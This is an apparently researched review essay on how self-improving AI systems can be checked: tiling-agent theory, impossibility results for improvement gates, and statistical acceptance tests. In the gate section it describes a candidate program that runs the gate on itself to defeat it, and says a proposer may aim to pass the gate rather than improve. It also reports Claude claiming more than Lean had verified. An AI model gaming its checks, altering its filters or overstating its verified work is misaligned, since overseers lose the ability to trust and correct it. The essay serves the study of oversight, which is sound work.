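Reliable reasoning is of little use if the successor applies it to a different goal. A Gödel machine judges any change to its utility function by its present one, and there is an old argument that rational agents in general will keep their goals because they judge changes in this way. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses three kinds of agent to show when this argument is correct.

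- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future event by the utility function that it will have at the time. It has every reason to install a function that gives the top score to everything.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its present function but doesn't take into account that a modification will change its later behaviour. It sees no harm in a bad modification and may make one by accident.
- A *realistic* agent uses its present function and predicts what its modified self will do. Everitt and colleagues prove that it makes only modifications that leave its behaviour optimal by the present function.

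A designer therefore does not have to penalize self-modification. A blanket penalty would also discourage harmless changes, such as making the same computation faster. The proof assumes that neither the utility function nor the agent's beliefs about the world depend on the modifications themselves. It would not apply, for example, if a customer read the agent's code and refused to deal with certain versions.

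Many learning systems are not realistic agents in this sense. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), model-free reinforcement learners, which learn what to do without a model of the world, do not evaluate predicted futures by a current utility function. Off-policy methods such as Q-learning do not predict how a modification will affect later behaviour. If the system learns its utility function from data, the learned function may favour a modification.

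The theorem also assumes that the agent optimises perfectly. Tětek and colleagues (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study agents that fall slightly short of this. They find that the damage can grow exponentially if the agent sometimes picks slightly suboptimal actions, but does not grow over time if its values, model of the environment or discount rate are a little off.

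Discounting explains how. Suppose an agent can earn up to 1 point per step, discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, and overlooks differences below 0.01 points. A modification that forfeits every reward from 66 steps ahead onwards reduces present value by at most about 0.0096 points, so the agent may accept it. Without the modification, the agent would have reconsidered at step 66, when the same loss would be worth up to 10 points. An agent that can modify itself can therefore commit all its later versions to an early mistake that they would otherwise have avoided. Since any real system is at best approximately optimal, this result is probably a better guide to practice than the reassuring one.

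### Tiling without proofs

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport return to expected utility in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They seek simpler tiling results by using Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In their terms, a parent trusts a successor if the parent would not prefer to modify it when given the chance.

Many standard decision theories fail this test. Suppose that a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for \$10. On tails, it pays the agent \$100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to gain \$45 on average. But an agent that updates on what it sees will refuse to pay once the coin has landed heads, so before the toss it would like to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. An agent that follows *updateless decision theory* (UDT) instead chooses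 the response it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, so it doesn't have this reason to rewrite itself.

The first theorem in *Understanding Trust* covers a version of UDT that picks a complete policy, one response for every possible observation, in a single step. For every policy that involves self-modification, there is another with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification. If reward depends only on outward behaviour, the two policies are worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes no later decisions that it would need to trust.

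Their main theorem covers a version that chooses one response at a time. For an observation $o$ and a self-modifying action $a_m$, it states

$$E(u\mid \pi(o)=a_m)\;\le\;\max_{a}\,E(u\mid\pi(o)=a),$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $u$ is utility and the maximum runs over ordinary actions. The agent knows that its later choices will follow the same rule, but it doesn't know what they will be. The assumptions are heavy. Each modification may change only one response and may not trigger further modifications. The agent must also avoid traps such as choosing a red button worth \$5 because it expects its other self to choose red, when two green choices would have paid \$10.

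The most doubtful assumption, *faith in joint argmax*, requires the agent to know (or overestimate) how good its best future choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The theorem also rules out only a strict preference for removing a safeguard, so an indifferent agent may keep the safeguard or remove it.

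*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up, relaxes the assumption of perfect knowledge to allow an error $\varepsilon$. It shows that the advantage of a self-modification is then at most $\varepsilon$, because later steps of the proof do not amplify the error. For an agent that learns over many rounds, the average error goes to zero under further conditions. In one variant, the agent commits to trying every combination of actions infinitely often, though ever more rarely. It can do this without making an irreversible modification, because an equivalent pair of ordinary actions reveals the same value.

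An average error that goes to zero still allows serious mistakes. If the error is 1 in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on, the average after a million rounds is only 0.000007, but one permanent modification in any of those rounds could ruin the system. Trying every combination is also a poor plan where some ordinary actions are catastrophic. The proof assumes that parent and successor share one set of probabilities. The follow-up lists a successor with its own inductor as an open question, although that is the case that matters when an AI system trains a new model.

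Demski has since moved towards that case. *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research mentoring programme MATS, describes a current project that uses one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent AI progress, in order to study when the first should trust the second. In the 2026 post *what comes with cheap math*, Demski reports working on this question with Anson Berns and with Claude, which wrote proofs in Lean. Several times, checking what the proofs covered revealed big gaps between what Claude had claimed and what Lean had verified. Demski also lists gaps between the model and reality, including that the model ignores self-fulfilling predictions.

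### Whether a fixed checker makes the obstacle irrelevant

Much of this effort may be unnecessary if the successor can never replace its checker. Suppose people place a proof checker for $T$ outside the system and allow no action without a valid proof that it is safe. If they are right that $T$ is sound, every action is safe, however often the part of the system that proposes actions changes. No version of the system has to prove anything about $T$'s reliability. Weaver similarly suggests letting the second agent think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its source code it may rewrite.

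A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's call for help with tiling research, argued for learning systems that keep some "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm. The AI that such an algorithm produces can still become very powerful, and its good properties may be easier to prove. Demski replied that the Löbian approach was no longer interesting anyway, because probabilistic results seem strong enough and their solutions are less suspicious. But Demski did not accept that fixing the learning algorithm settles the matter, because if nobody knows what algorithm the trained system has learned, nobody can rule out that it includes agents with their own views on self-improvement. The commenter answered that a good guarantee would have to show that such subsystems are contained.

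Both points seem right, because they concern different arrangements. A fixed proof checker removes the need for self-trust as long as every consequential action passes through it. A fixed training algorithm is a much weaker safeguard because it determines how the system learns but doesn't check what the system then does.

The difficulty returns if the checkers can also improve themselves. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) considers a tower of supervisors, each of which can run any program and modify itself. It proves that no general procedure can determine whether a supervisor's verdicts will survive its next modification, and adding another supervisor of the same kind does not solve the problem. The theorem does not cover a checker that never changes, but such a checker limits the system to the axioms it started with. If a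 valuable change needs stronger axioms, such as those that would settle the 215-state machine, the old checker cannot certify the new one, and people have to decide whether to trust the new checker.

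## What no automatic gate can decide

A gate that requires proofs misses improvements that have no proof. Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic gate, including a test suite or a language model reviewer, can accept every real improvement and nothing else if the score depends on what programs do without any time limit. This holds for any method that a computer can carry out and that always finishes with a verdict.

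### A candidate that does the opposite of the verdict

Moser and colleagues number all programs and treat an agent as one of them. A program may run forever on some inputs, but the gate $V$ always halts with 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). As in the argument about proof gates, the score $J$ is 1 if a program outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. In Theorem 1, they state that no gate is both sound and complete for this score.

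Suppose that $V$ were such a gate. Let the incumbent $p$ be a program that prints 0 and stops, so $J(p)=0$. Now take a candidate $q$ that runs the gate on itself and does the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

$$q(0)=1-V(p,q).$$

- If $V$ accepts $q$, then $q$ prints 0 and is no better than $p$, so $V$ is not sound.
- If $V$ rejects $q$, then $q$ prints 1 and is an improvement, so $V$ is not complete.

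Since $V$ always halts, $q$ does too, and one of the two cases must occur.

The suspicious step is that $q$ has to contain its own number. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 makes this legitimate. It says that for any computable procedure $f$ that turns every program into a program, some program $e$ behaves exactly like $f(e)$. Here $f(e)$ is the program that computes $V(p,e)$ and prints 0 for "accept" and 1 for "reject". Producing $f(e)$ only requires pasting the number $e$ into a template. The program $e$ comes from a short construction:

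1. For each number $x$, let $d(x)$ be the program that first runs program $x$ with $x$ as its input. If a number comes out, $d(x)$ then runs the program with that number on its own input.
2. Getting from $x$ to $f(d(x))$ is mechanical, so some program $v$ does it.
3. Let $e=d(v)$. By step 1, $e$ runs $v$ on $v$, which yields $f(d(v))=f(e)$, and then behaves like $f(e)$.

Setting $q=e$ completes the proof.

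For the coding agent, $q$ would be a patch that includes a copy of the gate, runs it on the patch, and breaks the file editor if the gate accepts the patch. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, used the same trick to show that no program can detect viruses perfectly. The counterexample is a program that runs the detector on itself and infects other files only if the detector clears it.

The proof works for any score that depends only on a program's outputs, not on how it is written, provided that some program scores higher than another. Expected reward or the share of tasks solved without a time limit would also work. Dividing the work among a proposing agent, a reviewing agent and a coordinator does not avoid the problem, because a single program can simulate all three. The proof still applies as long as replacing the proposer can change whether the system succeeds.

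The gate loses little in this proof, however. If it rejects $q$, then $q$ does the same thing as a one-line program that prints 1, which the gate could accept instead. Rejecting one way of writing an improvement is a milder failure than missing the improvement altogether.

### How much of this is Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given *non-trivial semantic property*. A property is semantic if it depends only on the program's input-output behaviour, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Having more than 100 lines is not a semantic property, and a computer can check it by counting the lines.

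*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, illustrates the theorem with a safety property. For any harmless program, one can write a second program that runs the first and, if it halts, executes an unsafe function. The second program is unsafe exactly if the first one halts. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program is unsafe would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible.

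Once the incumbent is fixed, "better than the incumbent" is a non-trivial semantic property of the candidate, so Moser and colleagues call Theorem 1 close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) also lists the undecidability of improvement among its results.

Moser and colleagues list three contributions: an explicit candidate that defeats the gate, a theorem about searching for improvements, and conditions under which the guarantees return. The first is the least new, since one standard proof of Rice's theorem uses Kleene's theorem to build the same kind of self-contradicting program. But it memorably illustrates a real risk, that a proposer able to predict the gate can try to pass it instead of pursuing the goal. The paper comes with a Lean formalisation of its three theorems.

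### Finding one improvement is no easier

A developer does not need to judge every candidate correctly. It would be enough to have a *searcher*, a program that looks through a list of proposals and returns an improvement whenever the list contains one. The searcher may read the code of the generator, the program that produces the list. By Theorem 2, no searcher can do this for every incumbent and every generator without sometimes returning a proposal that is not an improvement.

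The proof moves the trap into the generator. Its first proposal is a program $q$ that runs the searcher on this very generator and prints 0 if the searcher picks $q$, and 1 otherwise. Every other proposal is a copy of the incumbent, which prints 0. The searcher has three options:

- It picks $q$. Then $q$ prints 0 and is no improvement.
- It picks another proposal. That is a copy of the incumbent, so it is no improvement either.
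- It reports that the list contains no improvement. Then $q$ prints 1, and the searcher has missed it.

Theorem 2 also follows without a hostile generator. If the list contains only a program that prints 1, a perfect searcher would have to solve the halting problem, just as a complete proof gate would. The construction by Moser and colleagues also shows that the search can fail even when the incumbent is trivial and everybody knows what it does.

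### Random, hidden and changing gates

Real gates often involve chance. Suppose a gate flips coins and may err, but accepts every improvement with probability at least 2/3 and every other change with probability at most 1/3. Moser and colleagues show that this gate cannot exist either. If it flips ten coins per decision, there are 1,024 possible sequences. An ordinary program can run the gate on all of them and accept the change if the gate accepts it in at least half. That program would never err and would use no chance, so its existence would contradict Theorem 1. The argument also works when the number of flips varies, as long as every sequence leads to a verdict, because each pair of programs then has only finitely many sequences to check.

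The result is narrower than "randomness does not help" because the limit of 1/3 has to hold for each pair of programs separately. A gate can be right 99% of the time about the changes one proposer tends to make without contradicting the theorem, even if it is always wrong about some strange program.

A developer could instead keep the gate's code secret so that the proposer cannot copy it into a candidate. The candidate that defeats the gate still exists, so the gate is still not sound and complete for all programs, but the proposer may never find that candidate. Moser and colleagues therefore call secrecy a defence against a specific attacker. This defence wears off because every acceptance or rejection reveals something about the gate to the proposer.

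A gate might also change with experience. At any moment it is in some state $s$, and with $s$ fixed it is an ordinary gate $V_s$, so Theorem 1 applies, though which candidate defeats the gate depends on $s$.

### What a time limit restores

The impossibility no longer holds if the developer accepts a score with a time limit. Let $J_T(p)=1$ if $p$ halts on input 0 within $T$ steps and outputs 1, and $J_T(p)=0$ otherwise. Theorem 3 also limits the searcher to the first $B$ proposals and the generator to $T_E$ steps for each one. The searcher can then check all of these proposals.

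1. It runs the incumbent for at most $T$ steps to find $J_T(p)$.
2. It runs the generator for at most $T_E$ steps to obtain the next proposal, and skips that proposal if it is not ready.
3. It runs the proposal for at most $T$ steps and returns it if it scores higher than the incumbent. Otherwise it goes on to the next.
4. After $B$ proposals without success, it reports that it found no improvement.

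This search always finishes, and whatever it returns has a higher time-limited score. If all $B$ proposals arrive in time and at least one improves that score, the searcher finds an improvement. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because $J_T$ depends on speed as well as output, so two programs that always give the same answers can have different values of $J_T$.

The self-referring candidate fails here because it runs out of time. Suppose $q$ is first on the list and finishes in $t$ steps, with $t\le T$. Within those steps, $q$ has to run the searcher, which has to run $q$ to its end. That already takes $t$ steps, and $q$ still has to print its answer. So $q$ would take more than $t$ steps, which contradicts the assumption, and it therefore cannot finish within $T$ steps. Its score is $J_T(q)=0$, and the searcher correctly passes over it.

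Predicting the verdict with a shortcut could save a candidate time but wouldn't help it, because the searcher scores what the candidate prints. A candidate that predicts "accept" and prints 0 gets rejected, so its prediction was wrong.

The limits can vary with the programs involved, provided the searcher can compute them in advance. Moser and colleagues also extend the result to agents that act in an environment for a fixed number of steps. They assume finitely many possible actions and observations, a computing limit for each step, and probabilities and rewards that are fractions the gate can calculate. If rewards can be arbitrary computable real numbers, no algorithm can always tell whether two expected rewards are equal. The gate can then accept a change only if an approximation shows a gain above a fixed margin.

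A decidable check can still require a lot of computation. With 20 proposals, 100 tasks and five minutes per task, checking the incumbent and every proposal can take 175 hours on one machine. In the interactive case, ten possible observations at each of 20 steps allow up to $10^{20}$ histories. The guarantee covers only the time-limited score, which can rise while the true score falls.

### How far the impossibility reaches

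Theorems 1 and 2 are about the worst case over infinitely many programs. For any finite list of changes, a table with the right answer for each is a sound and complete gate. Nobody may know the right answers, but that difficulty comes from the particular programs, not from Theorem 1. The theorem rules out a universal method, but since any developer will consider only finitely many changes, it gives little information about how often a given gate will err. Cohen made a similar point about viruses. For any particular virus, some scheme can detect it, but an attacker who knows that scheme can then write a virus that evades it.

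The theorem does not apply to several kinds of gate. A gate can be sound but incomplete, as proof gates are. A developer can also restrict the proposer to changes whose effect on the score is computable. For example, the coding agent might be allowed to replace its routines only with faster ones from a library of replacements that provably give the same output. The gate then only has to decide which routine is faster, but the agent will never learn to do anything new this way.

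The theorem also does not cover gates that consult people, because a person is not a computer program that the candidate could run. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on judgements from outside the loop. This is a fairly weak reason by itself, because the theorem does not cover careless reviewers either, and the lack of a theorem against human review is not evidence that it works.

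### The argument that safe general AI cannot be verified

Other papers draw much stronger conclusions from the same mathematics. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) that strict containment of a superintelligence is infeasible, assuming that the superintelligence would include a program able to run every possible program on input as complex as the state of the world. CSER replied that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers reason about particular programs that they can design to be easy to check. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. An AI could also be built not to run arbitrary subroutines.

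The most elaborate argument of this kind applies to self-modification. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, which appeared in June 2026, concludes that no system can be both genuinely general and verifiably safe over time. It rests on these definitions:

- An *alignment property* $P$ is the set of input-output behaviours that count as safe. All behaviours outside the set count as unsafe.
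- A *narrow AI* works within a logic simple enough for an algorithm to settle every question in it. An *AGI* can express any computable function, and its logic includes ordinary arithmetic.
- A *transition operator* $\Phi$ is any computable rule that turns a program $x$ into its modified version $\Phi(x)$.
- $\Phi$ is *disruptive* if it makes at least one safe program unsafe, and does not turn a program that never answers anything into a safe one. (The paper counts never answering as unsafe.)

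Suppose also that what a modified program does depends only on what the original did, not on its text. Then, by the paper's Theorem 7, no algorithm can decide for every $x$ whether $x$ and $\Phi(x)$ have the same safety status when $\Phi$ is disruptive. The proof, which applies Rice's theorem to the property "modification leaves the safety status unchanged", is correct. According to a corollary, even if a program is known to be safe now, no algorithm can decide whether it will be safe after the next modification, and lasting certification is available only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

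That corollary does not follow, and the paper's own example of a disruptive operator refutes its first half. In the example, a program is safe if it halts on every input. The modification keeps the program's answer to input 0 and makes it run forever on all other inputs. This makes every safe program unsafe, so an algorithm that always answers "safety will be lost" is right about all safe programs. The problem in Theorem 7 is hard here only because nobody can tell in general which programs are safe now, and the corollary assumes this is already known.

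A small variation refutes the other half. The definition of safety stays the same, but the modification now adds 2 to the program's answer if the answer is even, and makes the program run forever if it is odd. This operator is disruptive because it makes the program that always answers 1 run forever. But if the first version always answers 0, its successors answer 2, then 4, then 6. The behaviour changes with every version, yet a one-line induction proves that all of them are safe.

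The larger conclusion also depends on how the paper defines generality. A system limited to changes from a provably safe set cannot modify itself freely, so it is not general in the paper's sense, however capable it is. The paper acknowledges that Theorem 7 need not apply if $\Phi$ allows only a small, fixed set of transformations, though the system then loses some capacity for self-improvement. The size of that loss matters a great deal, but it cannot be determined from computability theory.

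In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) also start from Rice's theorem but reach almost the opposite conclusion. They accept that nobody can verify arbitrary AI systems, and propose building systems from parts with proven properties, using only operations that preserve those properties. They also want every system to halt within a fixed number of steps. For a network with $L$-bit inputs, a computer could then in principle check all $2^L$ inputs. An agent that calls such a network repeatedly may still run forever, so it needs its own step limit.

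A developer has to establish one property for the versions that the system can actually reach, and a single proof can cover infinitely many of them. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) gives the standard example of a sorting algorithm, which people trust because a proof covers every list, not because it has sorted many lists correctly. The June 2026 paper objects that checking one finite system is not enough, because self-modification might lead to any other. It cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide for every statement whether it holds in all finite structures, but a developer does not need an algorithm that general.

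Agarwal argues that no verifier for AI systems can be sound, complete and fast. One example is a program that outputs 1 when its input, a number between 0 and 1, exceeds a threshold $\theta$. The program counts as safe if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. Versions with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same output for every input outside that gap, so a verifier whose tests all fall outside it cannot tell them apart. This is a valid objection to relying on tests, but a verifier that reads the code can compare $\theta$ with 0.05. The weights of a large neural network are much harder to read. Agarwal also points out that today's language models cannot, strictly speaking, run every program, because they have fixed context windows and finite precision. Undecidability therefore does not apply to them, and the proven obstacle is the amount of computation that verification requires.

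CSER's suggestion that an AI should not run arbitrary subroutines is hard to apply to a coding agent, whose job is to write and run new programs. The developer can instead restrict what any program can do. If the agent's code runs in a sandbox that blocks all writes outside one folder, nobody has to determine in advance which programs would try to write elsewhere. Melo and colleagues propose a filter based on the same principle, in which a function checks each output and replaces any it rejects with an approved one. The guarantee then holds for any model the filter is applied to, including a successor, provided that the successor cannot alter the filter and someone has been able to specify which outputs the function should approve.

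The impossibility argument fails for systems built to be verifiable, at least for properties that a developer can enforce with an enclosure or filter. Improvement can't be enforced this way. An enclosure can stop a bad write to disk, but no filter can make a system better at fixing bugs. Determining which of two versions is better usually requires measuring them.

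## Accepting changes on statistical evidence

The measured difference between two versions depends partly on luck, so a gate that relies on measurements will sometimes accept a bad change. A developer can limit how often this happens by requiring strong evidence from fresh test data. Researchers designed such gates for other purposes before anyone built one for a self-improving AI system, and they ran into two problems that the later designs had to solve.

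### Two earlier designs

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, from rewards. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm that lets the user set a minimum performance and an error probability $\delta$. The algorithm returns a policy that performs below the minimum with probability at most $\delta$. It evaluates new policies on data recorded from earlier ones, so it can detect a bad policy without running it.

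A second algorithm in the paper repeats this step to keep improving the policy. The paper's original bound on the chance of accepting a bad policy over $k$ rounds was $2\delta$. Thomas (2017) replaced it with $k\delta$ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. If $\delta$ is 5%, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds and guarantees nothing. The actual risk may be lower, as it is for independent rounds. But these rounds share training data, and Thomas left open whether the bound for independent rounds still holds.

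The other problem came up in medicine, where a company can easily retrain a diagnostic program every month. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting companies deploy such updates without a new review if they followed a procedure agreed in advance. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied what that procedure should be. They measured a program by its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). In their simulations, an update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than five points and at least one rose.

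Suppose one update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next raises sensitivity by 1.25 points and lowers specificity by 2.5. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points. When Feng and colleagues simulated a policy that compared each update only with the latest approved version, it approved about nine updates, and both measures fell from 0.79 to about 0.72. Drug researchers call this *bio-creep*, and it can occur when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last.

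More careful testing would not have prevented the decline, because each of those updates could meet the definition of acceptable. Feng and colleagues instead required an update to be acceptable relative to every version approved so far, which kept both measures at about 0.78. Comparing updates only with the original version is not enough. In a simulation where the proposed updates alternately got worse and better, that policy approved more than 40 versions and ended at 0.75, while the policies that compared updates with all approved versions ended at 0.80.

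A gate that requires a strict improvement on a single score avoids bio-creep, because if each version is better than the one before, the last is better than the first. The gate must still account for errors that add up over many rounds.

### How often a higher score is misleading

Many self-improving agents accept changes without any statistical error control. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) accepts an edit if the agent's pass rate rises on at least one of two task sets and falls on neither. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) adopts an edit without comparing scores, provided the edit stays within a length limit and passes a few engineering checks, such as completing a trial run. Of the four models Xu tested, three ended with a higher average score than they had with the starting harness, and one ended with a lower score.

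*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured how often the rule "keep the change if the score went up" goes wrong. A separate language model proposed changes to the instructions of small language models that solved mathematics problems. ZayxShawn applied the rule to scores on the same 40 problems each time, then checked the decisions on 120 fresh ones. In one experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction whose removal would bring a large gain. On average, the rule captured much of this gain, but 30–42% of the changes it accepted did not help on the fresh problems. In another experiment, where no real improvement was available, the rule still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. Of these, 72–100% brought no gain, and the most fragile model lost 4.9 points.

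The cause is repeated comparison on the same small set, which lets through candidates that were merely lucky.

### A test that the gate can check at any time

ZayxShawn's alternative runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same problems and ignores those that both solve or both fail. If the candidate is no better, it wins at most half of the remaining problems on average. The gate tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with \$1 and bets half of the current total on the candidate each time. A win multiplies the total by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The gate accepts the candidate once the total reaches \$20. Eight wins in a row are enough, since $1.5^8\approx 25.6$. With one loss, the candidate needs ten wins.

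In general, let $X_i$ be $+1$ if the candidate wins the $i$-th of these problems and $-1$ if it loses, and let $\lambda$ be the fraction that the gambler stakes. After $n$ problems, the gambler has

$$E_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1+\lambda X_i),$$

and the gate accepts when $E_n\ge 1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the error probability that the developer will tolerate. A threshold of \$20 corresponds to 5%.

The justification is short. If the candidate is no better, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so the gambler's expected money never exceeds \$1. This is still true if the gambler stops on reaching \$20. But anyone who reached \$20 with a probability above 1/20 would have more than \$1 on average, so the probability can be at most 1/20. This is a case of Ville's inequality:

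$$\Pr(E_n\ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } n)\le\alpha.$$

The phrase "for some $n$" makes the test *anytime-valid*, meaning that the bound on the gambler holds no matter when the gate checks the results. The error probability of an ordinary test applies only to a sample size chosen in advance, so someone who checks after every problem and stops at the first favourable result will err more often. With an anytime-valid test, the gate can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In ZayxShawn's experiment with the planted instruction, the gate used about 18% fewer evaluations than the simple rule.

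In that experiment, the betting gate accepted only the real improvement. With the largest model, accuracy under the gate rose by 74 points on average and varied little between runs, whereas under the simple rule it rose by 54 points and varied widely. The gate is also more conservative, and when ZayxShawn planted a milder instruction, accuracy rose by 14 points under the gate and 18 under the simple rule.

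The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so over a long run it has the same weakness as the algorithm that Thomas corrected. It also assumes that a candidate that is not a real improvement has no better than an even chance on the next problem. That is doubtful when every round uses the same 40 problems, because earlier results on those problems influenced which changes the system kept. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, point out that neither keeping the test set secret nor correcting for the number of comparisons removes this dependence. They recommend fresh samples or methods designed for reusing a test set.

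### One error budget for the whole run

The Statistical Gödel Machine, which Wu and colleagues introduced in October 2025 and revised in September 2026, deals with both points. It requires fresh draws for every decision and sets one *error budget* $\delta$ for the whole run, which is the total probability of wrong acceptance that the developer allows across all changes. One round works as follows.

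1. The proposer suggests changes, and the developer may screen them on development data.
2. The system freezes the chosen candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test, so that none of them can change once results come in.
3. It reserves a part $\alpha_k$ of the error budget for this attempt, the $k$-th, before it sees any of the new data.
4. It runs both versions on the same freshly drawn tasks. If the test reaches its threshold, the candidate replaces the incumbent. Otherwise the incumbent stays.
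5. It records the amount spent, even if the attempt failed or broke off, and the next round starts from whichever version is now in use.

Let $\mu_k$ be the candidate's expected score minus the incumbent's. Attempt $k$ ends in a *false acceptance*, $B_k$, if the gate accepts the candidate although $\mu_k\le 0$. Changes with no effect count as false acceptances too. The trajectory theorem has two assumptions. Given everything that happened before attempt $k$, a candidate with $\mu_k\le0$ must pass with probability at most $\alpha_k$, and the reserved parts must never add up to more than $\delta$. Then

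$$\Pr(\text{at least one false acceptance in the whole run})\le\delta.$$

The proof takes three steps.

1. Consider one attempt and everything that came before it. If the candidate is an improvement, a false acceptance is impossible. If it is not, the test accepts it with probability at most $\alpha_k$. Averaging over all possible histories gives $\Pr(B_k)\le E[\alpha_k]$.
2. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. This is the *union bound*, and it holds whether or not the events are independent. Hence $\Pr(B_1\cup B_2\cup\dots)\le\sum_k E[\alpha_k]$.
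3. The reserved parts add up to at most $\delta$ in every possible run, so their expected sum is at most $\delta$ too.

So, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every accepted change raises the expected score. The proposer may learn from all earlier results, because step 1 takes the history into account. The theorem does not guarantee that the gate will accept any change.

If nobody knows how many attempts there will be, the parts must get smaller fast enough for an endless series to stay within the budget. Wu and colleagues suggest $\alpha_k=\delta/[k(k+1)]$, which works because

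$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}=\delta\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\left(\frac1k-\frac1{k+1}\right)=\delta.$$

With a budget of 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5% and the tenth gets about 0.045%. The gambler's threshold rises from \$40 to \$2,200. Failed attempts count too, so a developer who tests many weak candidates makes it harder for a later good one to pass.

The certificate covers only the object that the gate froze. If the candidate is a trained model, that object is one particular set of weights, and the evidence doesn't show that the same training recipe would produce an equally good model next time. To certify the recipe, the developer would have to compare many training runs, which takes far more compute than running a finished model on more tasks.

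### How much evidence a small gain needs

For a simpler test with a fixed sample size, Wu and colleagues give a number of paired tasks that is enough to detect a real gain $\mu$ with probability at least $1-\beta$:

$$n>\frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln\frac1{\alpha_k}}+\sqrt{\ln\frac1\beta}\right)^2.$$

Suppose a candidate for the coding agent has a task success rate ten percentage points higher than the incumbent's, so $\mu=0.1$. It is the tenth candidate tested, the budget is 5%, and the developer wants an 80% chance of accepting it.

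- The level is $\alpha_{10}=0.05/110\approx0.00045$, and $\sqrt{\ln 2200}\approx2.774$.
- An 80% chance means $\beta=0.2$, and $\sqrt{\ln 5}\approx1.269$.
- The sum is about 4.043 and its square about 16.34. Multiplying by $2/0.01=200$ gives 3,269 tasks.

At up to five minutes per task and version, this comparison could take 545 hours on one machine. SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks.

The schedule accounts for a fairly small part of this. The first candidate would need 2,035 tasks and the hundredth about 4,540. The size of the gain matters much more, since a gain of one percentage point would require 100 times as many tasks. The formula gives a sufficient number for this test, and a better test may need fewer.

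With less data, the gate misses most small improvements. Wu and colleagues calculated how often the betting test would accept a candidate with a gain of 0.1 if it could use at most 512 results, each either $+1$ or $-1$. The test accepts the candidate 28.7% of the time at an error level of 5%, but only 4.6% of the time at the error level for the tenth attempt.

The size of the stake is a problem as well as the shrinking budget. The gambler stakes 20% each time, slightly too much for a gain of 0.1, so the money typically does not grow. The best possible test of the same 512 results would accept the candidate 73.3% of the time at the 5% level, but only 14.6% of the time at the tenth attempt, so no choice of stake would get most small improvements accepted at that point. A mixture of six different stakes did worse than the original, at 1.7%.

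### What the budget achieved in experiments

Wu and colleagues tried several gates on a small problem where they could calculate the correct decisions. The system computes integrals numerically, and each change makes its steps finer or coarser. Its score is the share of 36 functions that it integrates to within an error of 0.001. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds for each gate.

| Gate | Runs with a false acceptance | Final score | Paired evaluations per run |
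|---|---|---|---|
| Screening on eight tasks only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a test at 5% each time | none | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then tests within a total budget of 5% | none | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject every change | none | 47.2% | 0 |

The full method eliminated the observed errors and raised the final score by nearly two points, but used about 8.9 times the resources of screening alone. Seeing no errors in 2,000 runs is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.19%. Testing each change at the 5% level, without a shared error budget, did just as well with slightly fewer resources. When Wu and colleagues reduced the permitted error to 0.0001, screening alone made no errors and reached the same final score as the full method with about a third of the resources.

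The drawback of a shared budget is clearer in the other simulation, where candidates included helpful, useless and harmful changes. False acceptances occurred in 0.15–0.20% of runs with the shared budget and in 3.35–3.95% of runs with separate 5% tests. Nearly all of the difference came from changes with no effect. The separate tests accepted a harmful change in at most one of 2,000 runs in each setting. In the two settings where no change gained more than 0.1, the shared budget produced only about a quarter as much improvement as the separate tests.

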